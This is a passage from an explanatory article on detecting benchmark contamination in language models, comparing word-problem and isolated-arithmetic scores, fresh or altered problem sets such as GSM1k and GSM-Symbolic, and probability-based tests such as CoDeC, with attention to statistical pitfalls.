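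The best control is to start the model's response with "Answer:" so that the number has to come next. Baherwani and colleagues did this where they could, but the interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow it. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic like Greenblatt's, though discarded outputs may have raised the score. If the score is roughly right, any inversion in GPT-5.5 on this kind of arithmetic would have to be very small, even with direct answering.

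If the evaluator cannot set the opening words of the response, the safest course is to keep a problem only when the model answered both versions directly, so that the two scores cover the same problems. Filtering each version separately could create an inversion if the model reasons more often on word problems, because only the easier word problems would remain while the arithmetic problems would still cover the full range of difficulty.

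Even when both versions allow written reasoning, a model may reason for longer on one than on the other. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems presented in four ways: alone, together with a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and as the second question in a chat. Compared with the problem alone, the other presentations shortened the reasoning in nearly every case, by up to 74%.

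The 74% reduction comes from Gemini 3 Flash on a set of difficult science questions, where its reasoning fell from 12,927 tokens to 3,334 when the problem came second in a chat. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. After the Shakespeare passage, the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same set fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. On olympiad mathematics, the losses were mostly on medium and hard problems, so school arithmetic may be affected less.

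Irrelevant text before a problem shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output more when its thinking mode was on. On MATH-500, the model wrote 53% fewer reasoning tokens with the mode on, compared with 19% shorter responses with it off. A few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten its reasoning by 18%.

Whether shorter reasoning makes an inversion more or less likely depends on the evaluator's design. Rodionov and colleagues studied irrelevant text, not the words of the problem itself, but if a story's extra words shorten the reasoning in the same way, they will lower the full-problem score and make an inversion less likely. An evaluator who puts many expressions into one prompt to save time, or who asks for the expression after the story in the same chat, may shorten the reasoning on the arithmetic and create an inversion. If the expression comes straight after the story, the model may also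 repeat its first answer.

The control is to ask every question in a separate chat with the same instructions and to record the length of the reasoning for each version. Padding an expression to control for prompt length may shorten the model's written reasoning about it, so padding and repetition are better suited to tests where the model answers directly.

### Familiar numbers and plausible answers

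Models calculate more accurately with numbers that are common in their training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurred in the public training data of GPT-J-6B, an early open model, and tested the model on sums and products of numbers below 100. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 25.5% of the products right. Its accuracy was 69 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. It was more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23.

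Razeghi and colleagues checked whether GPT-J was just repeating products it had memorised. They removed the combinations it answered correctly more than 85% of the time, which it had most likely memorised, and pretraining frequency still correlated with accuracy on the rest. They made no causal claim and did not test GSM8K. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

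Number frequency can produce an inversion when an evaluator compares a benchmark with randomly generated arithmetic. Benchmark stories tend to contain convenient quantities such as 20 sheep or 50 minutes, whereas Greenblatt's generator was as likely to pick −83 as 20. If the isolated arithmetic uses the same numbers as the story, number frequency cannot by itself produce an inversion, because a common number helps in both versions.

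The units in a word problem may help a model do the arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, given eight examples, converted minutes to seconds correctly 49.9% of the time, compared with 25.0% for multiplication in general. The conversion is just multiplication by 60, so the model may have been drawing on familiar pairs of numbers and units. But the comparison is rough, because they chose numbers that often occur next to units of time, and always multiplying by 60 is easier than multiplying by a different number each time.

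Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in four models to find out whether the models calculate arithmetic or remember it. They concluded that the models do neither and instead use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly favour the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron in Llama-3 8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to other features of the numbers. Together, they make the correct answer, 158, the most likely.

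To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell more on calculations that fit the pattern than on others, but it did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the answer. They caution that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic depends on parts of a model similar to those that store memorised text. They used loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions that serve many inputs and low for those that matter for only a few, such as a memorised passage. They removed low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept on different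 tasks.

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recalled facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The sheep problem comes from this study. The model solved it correctly before the edit. Afterwards, it wrote the same steps but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the arithmetic losses. A model of this size may have memorised arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may rely on specialised directions that few other tasks use. The example is also consistent with a third explanation, that the model had seen this GSM8K problem and the edit removed the memorised answer.

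Remembering arithmetic facts is different from remembering benchmark answers. A model that remembers that 4 × 20 is 80 can use the fact in the sheep story, in its expression and in any new problem that needs it. A model that remembers 260 as the answer to the sheep story gains nothing on the expression. In the formula for the full-problem score, arithmetic facts raise c and memorised benchmark answers raise m. The inversion gap is

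F − c = m − c[1 − (1 − m)a].

The bracket cannot be negative, so for a given a and m, a higher c never widens the gap and usually narrows it. Memorised arithmetic therefore tends to make an inversion less likely. The exception is arithmetic that a model has memorised in words but not in symbols. For example, it may answer "a quarter of a dozen" correctly and still get 12 × (1/4) wrong, which would make its accuracy inside stories, c′, higher than c. An evaluator can test for this by writing the calculation in words without the story, as in "a quarter of twelve".

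A story can also narrow the range of likely answers. A number of sheep must be a positive whole number, and someone who works 50 minutes at $12 an hour must earn a little less than $12. A model that fails to calculate the answer may therefore still guess it. If it guesses correctly with probability g, then g replaces m in the formula, and guessing produces an inversion only if g exceeds the same threshold. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the threshold is 23%, so the model would have to narrow the answer to about four equally likely candidates. With a = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the threshold is only 2%, so narrowing the answer to 45 candidates would be enough. Guessing is thus a stronger explanation for models that set up problems well but calculate badly. The inversion is also most sensitive to memorised answers in these models.

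This calculation overstates how much the story helps, because it assumes that a model never guesses on the bare arithmetic. A model that notices that 50/60 is below 1 can also estimate from the expression 12 × (50/60) that the answer is a little less than 12. To reduce the remaining difference, the evaluator can add context to the expression, for example by stating that the answer is a number of dollars below 12. New problems with everyday quantities also help, since a model can guess their answers without being able to recall them.

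### Errors of measurement

Wrong expressions matter most for strong models, because the true gap between their arithmetic and full-problem scores can only be small. Suppose a model gets 95% of arithmetic right, but 5% of the extracted expressions are wrong. Its measured arithmetic score will be about 90%, so a full-problem score of 93% will look like an inversion of 3 points even though the model is less accurate on full problems than on arithmetic.

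If the expression is right but the stored answer to the full problem is wrong, the full-problem score falls, which makes an inversion less likely. Greenblatt estimates that fewer than 98% of the answers in the competition set are correct, mainly because of mistakes in extracting the problems from PDF files. Checking each expression against the stored answer, as Cheng and colleagues did, finds disagreements, but a person then has to decide which one is wrong.

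Failures to extract an answer can affect scores much more. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-397B scored 0% on four-digit multiplication without solved examples and 90.6% with ten. Ten examples seem unlikely to have taught it to multiply, so the 0% may reflect answers in the wrong form. When the researchers added filler made of animal names to the prompt with ten examples, the score fell back to 0%, and in this case they found that the model had abandoned the short answer format for long outputs. An evaluator who sees only the scores could mistake such a failure for weak arithmetic, but reading a sample of the wrong answers from each version usually reveals it.

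The software and settings used to run a model also affect its scores. When Baherwani and colleagues ran their own copy of Qwen3.5-397B, it scored 90.6% on the full problems and 0.9% on the arithmetic expressions. Through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models, the same model scored 99.3% and 18.9%. Comparing a full-problem score from a published leaderboard with an arithmetic score measured on one's own computers could therefore show a large gap from this cause alone. Both tests should use the same service and settings.

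Small samples can make chance differences look meaningful. In Greenblatt's smaller run, which appears to have used 600 expressions, repetition raised Claude Haiku 3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 9.8%, with a p-value of 0.03. In the larger run, accuracy rose only from 9.5% to 10.0%. An inversion of two points on a few hundred problems could likewise be due to chance.

Testing many models and reporting the one with a gap has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator tests 17 models that are equally accurate on both versions, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant inversion. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁷, or about 35%. Dividing the significance level by the number of models, which gives about 0.003 here, keeps the overall risk below 5%.

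Reporting every comparison lets readers judge whether chance could explain the results. Leviathan and colleagues used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, at which chance would produce about seven significant results in 70 tests, split between gains and losses. They found 47 gains and no losses, far more than chance would produce. A claim based on one model is weaker, but the evaluator can strengthen it by choosing the model using half of the problems and measuring its inversion gap on the other half.

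## Tests that use new or altered problems

An evaluator can also look for memorised answers by testing a model on new problems that need the same skill but have different text or numbers. A model that works out its answers should do about as well as before, while a model that recalls them should do worse. Both the original and new sets consist of full problems, so the differences between a story and a bare expression do not bias the comparison.

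If a model can work out a share w of the problems in either set and has memorised the answers to a share m of the public ones, the earlier formula for an inflated score gives

drop = m(1 − w), and m = drop/(1 − w).

A model that solves 70% of the fresh problems and 78% of the public ones would have memorised about 27% of the public answers, assuming the two sets are equally hard. Most disputes over these tests concern that assumption.

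### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade-school math problems. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so Lee must sell them at $44 each. Annotators wrote each problem without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K problems with about the required number of steps. Other annotators then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then removed 170 more so that the answers would match GSM8K's in size.

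To test whether people could tell the two sets apart, 19 annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. Another 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.36 from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. So GSM1k does not seem harder, although 14 people are too few to detect a difference of a few per cent. Several Claude models also scored slightly higher on GSM1k, which suggests that it may be a little easier.

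The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. For a model that solves about 70% of each set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could plausibly explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

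The strongest models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Memorised answers add little to a strong model's score, so the lack of a drop does not show that the training data were clean.

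To look for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set, averaged per character. Models that found it more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues concluded that some models had partly memorised GSM8K, but that contamination was probably not the whole cause, because several models did not fit the pattern:

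- The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest text probabilities of all, but similar drops.
- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but a fairly low text probability. Its reward model may have leaked information about correct solutions.
- The Llemma models, whose public training data include a few GSM8K problems, had high text probabilities and almost no drop.

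Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may train on data resembling GSM8K, or choose the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Either could raise the public score without giving the model any test answers, and the formula would wrongly count the gain as memorisation. This objection applies less to an inversion, because although practice on similar stories improves formulation, even perfect formulation cannot raise a model's accuracy on full problems above its accuracy on the arithmetic in them.

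A set of new problems can also become less useful once it is public, because it can enter the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to releasing it by June 2025.

### Small changes to existing problems

Altering a published problem takes less work than writing a new one and keeps its structure. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used this method in an early check of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical web pages and papers. They took 20 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had answered correctly by majority vote over many attempts, and changed the wording or numbers by hand. The model did not do clearly better on the originals. This is more reassuring because choosing problems it had already solved should have favoured the originals.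 However, a test of 20 problems can reveal only heavy memorisation.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also searched the mathematical web pages in Minerva's training data for the 100 problems it most consistently answered correctly. They ranked passages by shared wording and read the top 250, but found none of the problems. In a third check, they discarded attempts that closely resembled the published solutions, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence that Minerva was not reciting solutions, but a model that recalled only the final number could still have written different working around it.

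Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) changed only the wording of the problems in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, their benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for an object with given properties, such as a matrix. They had GPT-4o reword the problems and tested 12 models on both versions. Only OpenAI's o1-mini did significantly worse on the reworded problems, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points. With 12 models tested, one such result could easily occur by chance, and the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had expected little contamination because they had already modified many of the competition problems.

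Rewording a problem is a weaker test than changing its numbers, because a model that recognises the paraphrase can still recall the answer. But new numbers may make the calculation harder.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 new versions of the 100-problem set. They tested 25 models, letting them reason in writing. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. They offered contamination as one explanation.

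When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, models' scores stayed closer to their scores on the originals than when they changed the numbers. Memorised answers could produce this pattern, because a model may recognise a familiar story and give the old answer, which is still right if only the names have changed but wrong if the numbers have. Harder arithmetic with the new numbers could also produce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded more broadly that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

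Their best-known result, a drop in accuracy of up to 65%, comes from a different test that added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis, five of which are smaller than average, and some models subtract those five from the total. A model can make this mistake whether or not it has memorised any answers, so the result is weak evidence of contamination.

In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on a newly written version of this test, because Apple had not released the original. Their overall accuracy again fell. But on the 117 of 945 questions where the added clause was clearly irrelevant, it fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so ambiguous clauses may explain much of its earlier drop.

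*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) raises a statistical objection to the results from problems with changed numbers. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its accuracy on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a difference of that size is unremarkable. In separate tests of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one, Llama-3 8B, did significantly better. Tests using one model from each of seven families found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest). However, the separate tests may have missed real drops because they treated the original and new versions as unrelated samples.

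The new numbers were also larger in at least one template. The original problem has 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls, while the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200. ICLR Blogposts used simple addition tests to estimate how often two models would get all three operations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. The difference, 4.5 points, is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama-3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. This template shows that larger numbers could have contributed to the overall drop, but one template is not enough to show how much.

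Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Eight showed a significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also found that numbers were larger across the dataset, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their logarithms:

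γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

The original toy problem mentions 62 toys in total, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, so γ is 5.1. Replacing these numbers with 250, 60, 50 and 40 would raise γ to 7.5.

After Długosz and colleagues allowed for γ, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This makes larger numbers a plausible cause of part of the drop. The effect may still exist in those four models, though, because a modest effect can easily miss significance with only 100 original problems.

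They then tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. Two asked for solutions in words, and two asked for a Python function, so that the computer did the arithmetic. They proposed different explanations for different models, including these:

| Model | When the difference remained significant | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | With the original prompt and simple rewording, but not with a structured layout | Trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which quantity |
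| Phi-2 | With every format in words, but not with code | Weak arithmetic |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B | Only with the original prompt | Patterns learned from training data |
| Llama-3 8B | Only with the original prompt; other word formats led to many empty answers | Trouble following a new format while solving a problem |

Długosz and colleagues present these as hypotheses that need tests of the models' internal workings. The explanation seems especially uncertain for Phi-2, where some memorisation, or training on very similar problems, remains plausible. The code formats would remove the benefit of memorised answers as well as the arithmetic mistakes, because a memorised final number is of little use when the model has to write the calculation as a function. With the structured layout in words, Phi-2's difference stayed significant even after the correction for larger numbers. Phi-2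 had also lost 6 points on GSM1k, where Zhang and colleagues had matched the sizes of the answers.

### Larger numbers without contamination

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the size of the numbers with GSM-Ranges, a generator that replaces the numbers in 100 GSM8K test problems at six levels. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the old one. The replacements run from 100 to 1,000 at level 2 and from one million to ten million at level 6, although in multiplications only one factor grows. Each level has 5,000 problems.

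Shrestha and colleagues separated errors of logic from errors of calculation. When a model's answer was wrong, they had GPT-4o translate its working into Python and then ran the code. If the code gave the correct answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, they counted a logical error. In a manual check of 200 cases, the method was right in 197.

The table gives logical errors for the original problems and level 1, and overall accuracy (100% minus both kinds of error) at three levels.

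| Model | Logical errors, originals | Logical errors, level 1 | Accuracy, level 1 | Accuracy, level 2 | Accuracy, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 24.3% | 72.1% | 54.4% | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 37.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5.1% | 94.8% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 5.0% | 94.6% | 88.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10% | 7.7% | 91.8% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
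| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 14.5% | 83.6% | 57.9% | 11.8% |

Shrestha and colleagues treated a rise in logical errors at level 1 as a possible sign of contamination, because new numbers of the same length should not change a problem's logic. The change in the logical error rate ranged from about +6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B to about −2 for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B. With only 100 original problems, Gemma's 18% logical error rate has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Using the same templates at both levels cancels some of that uncertainty, but most of the changes could still be noise.

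The fall in accuracy from level 1 to level 6 cannot come from memorised benchmark answers, because the problems at all six levels are new. Llama 3.2 3B's calculation and copying errors rose from 1.9% to 68.8%, and its logical errors from 14.5% to 19.4%. The model did slightly better at level 1 than on the original problems, where its accuracy was 81%. Its accuracy fell to 57.9% at level 2, so an evaluator who compared only that level with the originals might suspect heavy contamination.

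A model may also use less reasoning on problems it saw in training. OpenAI's o3-mini made few errors at any level, but used an average of 288 tokens at level 1 and 253 on the originals. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that contamination may have let it reach the original answers with less reasoning. Reasoning length could help detect contamination even when accuracy is too close to 100% to show a drop, although a model might also need less reasoning for a familiar type of problem.

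In a further experiment, Shrestha and colleagues took calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems and gave them back as isolated arithmetic. The models did much better, which suggests that arithmetic is harder inside a word problem. If so, an uncontaminated model is less likely to score lower on isolated arithmetic than on full problems. However, the experiment retested only calculations that the models had got wrong, and a model that makes occasional slips in both settings would also get most of those right the second time. A fair comparison would also retest the calculations that the models had got right.

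### New rules of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic instead of the numbers. It takes calculations annotated in GSM8K's solutions, such as 15 + 4 = 19, and applies one of nine new rules. For example, "+" might mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 equals 1,230, or every result might be negative. A model that recalls the usual result will normally be wrong. In some tests the prompt states the rule, and in others the model has to infer it from examples.

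Most models were better at applying a stated rule than at inferring one. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with a stated rule and no examples, but 47.3% with 512 examples and no stated rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule and 87.7% with the examples. Models often gave the ordinary result instead of following the new rule. With neither a rule nor examples, most scored just under 20%, because the ordinary result is sometimes correct by coincidence, as when "+" means "×" and the question is 2 + 2.

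A control experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the symbols' familiar meanings. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% after eight examples, nearly 68 points more than when they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols.

The ordinary result is poor evidence of contamination, however, because a model that has never seen GSM8K can also calculate that 15 + 4 is 19 and may default to ordinary arithmetic instead of applying the new rule.

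### Subtracting one inversion gap from another

Fresh problems and isolated arithmetic can correct for each other's weaknesses. An evaluator could measure the inversion gap on public problems and on matched fresh ones, then subtract. The gap on fresh problems estimates how much better or worse a model does on full problems than on their arithmetic when it has no memorised answers. Here is an example with invented figures:

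| | Full problems | Isolated arithmetic | Inversion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Fresh problems | 55% | 49% | 6 points |
| Difference | 7 points | 1 point | 6 points |

Even on problems that it cannot have memorised, the model scores 6 points lower on isolated arithmetic than on full problems, perhaps because the prompts are longer or the expressions have awkward brackets. Only the excess, the other 6 points of the gap, is a possible sign of contamination.

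The excess also gives a better estimate of the memorised share. If a clean model had the same gap on the public problems as on the fresh ones, it would score 50% + 6 points, or 56%, on the public problems. The memorised share would then be 0.06/0.44, or about 14%. The earlier bound, which attributes the whole inversion to memorised answers, is 0.12/0.50, or 24%.

This method can also detect contamination when there is no inversion. The model in an earlier example had a formulation accuracy of 80%, an arithmetic accuracy of 60% and memorised answers to 15% of the problems. It scored about 56% on the public problems, 4 points below its arithmetic accuracy. On fresh problems of the same difficulty it would score 48%, 12 points below. The excess is therefore 8 points, although neither set shows an inversion.

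Subtracting one inversion gap from the other cancels any factor that changes both by the same amount. This should remove most of the effects of prompt length, notation and guessing from context if the two sets have similar stories and the evaluator writes their expressions in the same way. The model must also use the same answering mode for both sets, and direct answering is again the better choice. The tests on GSM1k, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Ranges all allowed written reasoning, so the accuracy drops they found may understate the effect on direct answers.

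If the fresh set has larger numbers, their effect only partly cancels when the gaps are compared. For example, if they reduce a clean model's arithmetic accuracy from 60% to 50% and its formulation accuracy stays at 80%, its full-problem score falls from 48% to 40%, and its gap changes from −12 to −10 points. The excess would be −2 points, which could hide a little contamination. Unmatched random expressions, such as those from RandomCalculation, would make this problem worse.

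Other sources of error do not cancel:

- If the fresh stories are harder to understand, the model formulates fewer of them correctly and the excess rises.
- If the developer trained on stories similar to the public ones, formulation may improve more on the public set than on the fresh set, which also raises the excess.
- If the public arithmetic is in the training data too, accuracy on it may rise and reduce the excess.
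- If one set has more wrong expressions or wrong stored answers, the excess may move either way.

Changing the numbers in the public problems would reduce the first two errors, because the stories stay almost the same. The new numbers should have as many digits as the old ones, as at level 1 of GSM-Ranges. A contaminated model might also give the old answer to the new version, which would raise the excess further, but memorisation would still be the cause.

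Completely new problems, like those in GSM1k, are better for measuring how far a public score overstates general ability. But the gap between a model's public score and its score on the new problems may include the effects of training on similar problems.

Subtracting one gap from the other also combines their uncertainties. Suppose, as in the earlier example for McNemar's test, that a model gets only one of the two right, the full problem or its arithmetic, for 23% of the problems. With 1,319 public and 1,205 fresh problems, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the public gap, 1.4 for the fresh gap and 1.9 for the excess. An excess of 6 points would then be more than three standard errors from zero, but an excess of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With only 100 public problems, as in GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Ranges, the public gap alone would have a standard error of nearly 5 points.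 Generating more versions of each problem would do little to reduce that error, because there would still be only 100 originals.

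## Tests of recall and experiments with deliberate contamination

Testing a model on new problems can show that it does better on the public ones, but not that it has seen them. Other tests look for the benchmark text in the training data or for signs of it in the model's behaviour. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025) groups such tests by the access they require, and the table uses a similar grouping.

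| Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Search for overlap | The training data |
| Comparison of problems with and without solutions online | The model's answers and a web search |
| Probability of the benchmark text | The probability that the model gives each token |
| Completion of partial questions, or similarity of repeated answers | Only the text that the model writes |

None of these tests depends on how well a model does arithmetic, so they could provide an independent check on an inversion.

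### Searching the training data and the web

An overlap search looks for documents that share runs of words with the benchmark, as the filters described earlier do. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *DCR* that developers usually choose this method because it needs few resources. A match is better evidence than anything inferred from a model's behaviour, but the evaluator still has to check that the document contains the answer. When Mathis searched OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, complete pairs of question and solution were hard to find because some pages hid the solutions behind interactive elements.

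Outsiders can search the web instead. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, collected 272 university-level proof problems from textbooks and exams and reworded them by hand. They then used OpenAI's o3-deep-research to look for solutions online. It found solutions to 88 problems and none for 126. They excluded the other 58 as unclear. Experts graded proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1. On problems with online solutions, the average score was 0.017 higher and the pass rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

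This result does not rule out a modest effect. At the study's overall pass rate of 67.7%, the difference for a single model would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Averaging over five models would reduce it to about 3 points at best, so a real advantage of five points could go undetected. Some of the 126 problems may also have solutions in books that the models trained on. Since a proof earns full credit only if its argument is complete, recalling a final number would help much less than it would on GSM8K.

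### The probability of benchmark text

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can measure how familiar a text is to a model. The usual measure is the average log-probability of its n tokens,

ℓ(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Training on a text raises the probability a model gives it, but predictable text also gets a high probability. For example, a model may give a high probability to "How much did she earn?" at the end of a story about wages without having seen that story.

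Several methods try to correct for this. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%. Unseen text usually contains a few improbable tokens, such as an unusual name, which become more probable once the model has memorised the text. The Zlib ratio adjusts for repetitive wording by comparing the model's score with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. Zhang and colleagues compared the drops on GSM1k with a simpler measure of the same kind, the probability the model assigned to the text.

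As with completion tests, a good result on the question's text does not show that the model has memorized the answer. Scoring the answer's tokens separately only partly solves this problem, because a model that calculates the answer correctly also gives it a high probability.

### How CoDeC works

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a method called CoDeC, which measures how a text's probability changes when the model first reads another example from the same dataset. The procedure has four steps:

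1. Calculate ℓ for a target problem on its own.
2. Put another problem from the same dataset before it, and calculate ℓ for the target's tokens again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get Δ, and average Δ over several choices of the added problem.
4. Repeat this for every problem. The dataset's contamination score is the share of problems for which Δ is negative.

The added problem usually helps with an unseen dataset because it shows the model the format and style. A model that has memorised the target gains little from this, and the extra text may disrupt its recall. Suppose ℓ rises from −1.2 to −0.9 for an unseen problem and falls from −0.3 to −0.4 for a memorised one. CoDeC would flag only the memorised problem, where Δ is −0.1.

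The 2025 version of *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* reports tests on models whose training data are public. The tests compared datasets known to be in the training data with datasets published after the models' training cutoffs. CoDeC separated the two groups better than plain loss (the negative of ℓ), Min-K% and the Zlib ratio.

CoDeC scores a whole dataset, and Zawalski and colleagues say it distinguishes memorised data from data "outside the training distribution". A model that had trained on thousands of similar problems, but not on the test set, might also gain little from one more example, so CoDeC could give a high score even though the model had memorised no test answers.

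### GSM8K with redefined operators

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (October 2026) used CoDeC to check the benchmarks for their new training method for contamination. They added one example at a time, averaged over five random choices, and ignored the first ten tokens of each target. Their reference model was Pythia-1.4B, whose training data were fixed before GSM8K and MATH were released.

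They also tested GSM8K+, their own version of GSM8K. It keeps the stories and numbers but gives the four arithmetic operators new meanings, which differ from problem to problem. For example, "+" might mean a + b − 2. The prompt states the new definitions, and the solutions and answers change to match. The table shows the percentage of problems that CoDeC flagged.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
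|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

Senatorov and colleagues argue that GSM8K+ has the same wording, format and difficulty as GSM8K. Because the score on GSM8K+ was zero, they conclude that memorisation of GSM8K's text is "the only remaining explanation" for the higher scores.

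But the added examples could also raise confidence on GSM8K+ by showing how the definitions are laid out and how a solution applies them, even though they cannot teach the target's own operators, which differ from problem to problem. This would help any model that had not seen the format before. The average Δ on GSM8K+ was between 1.1 and 1.4. If these are natural logarithms, one example made a typical token three to four times as probable. Pythia, which had not seen GSM8K, also scored zero, so a large gain from the new format can occur without memorisation of the original.

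The zero does not show that the models had stopped recalling the stories, either, because most of the stories' words are still there. Suppose that the added example lowers the log-probability of 100 memorised story tokens by 0.1 each and raises that of 60 unfamiliar tokens, in the definitions and solution, by 3 each. The average is then

Δ = (−10 + 180)/160 ≈ +1.06,

and CoDeC does not flag the problem. A better control would add definitions to the original GSM8K as well, but with the ordinary meanings of the operators. Another would score only the story's tokens in both versions.

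The comparison with Pythia is more informative, but it has its own weaknesses. Pythia is older and smaller than the other models and has probably seen fewer school problems with worked solutions, so an example may teach it more. Running CoDeC on newer models with problems such as those in GSM1k would show how often it flags unseen problems of this type. The evidence for Qwen3-4B is also weaker than its 28.2% suggests. A randomly chosen Qwen3 problem had a lower Δ than a randomly chosen Pythia problem only about 53% of the time, compared with about 92% for Llama.

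If the models had memorised GSM8K text, it may not have come from the test set. Senatorov and colleagues built GSM8K+ from 7,043 problems, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so at least four-fifths came from the published training set. The problems they audited probably also came mostly from the training set, which developers can legitimately train on.

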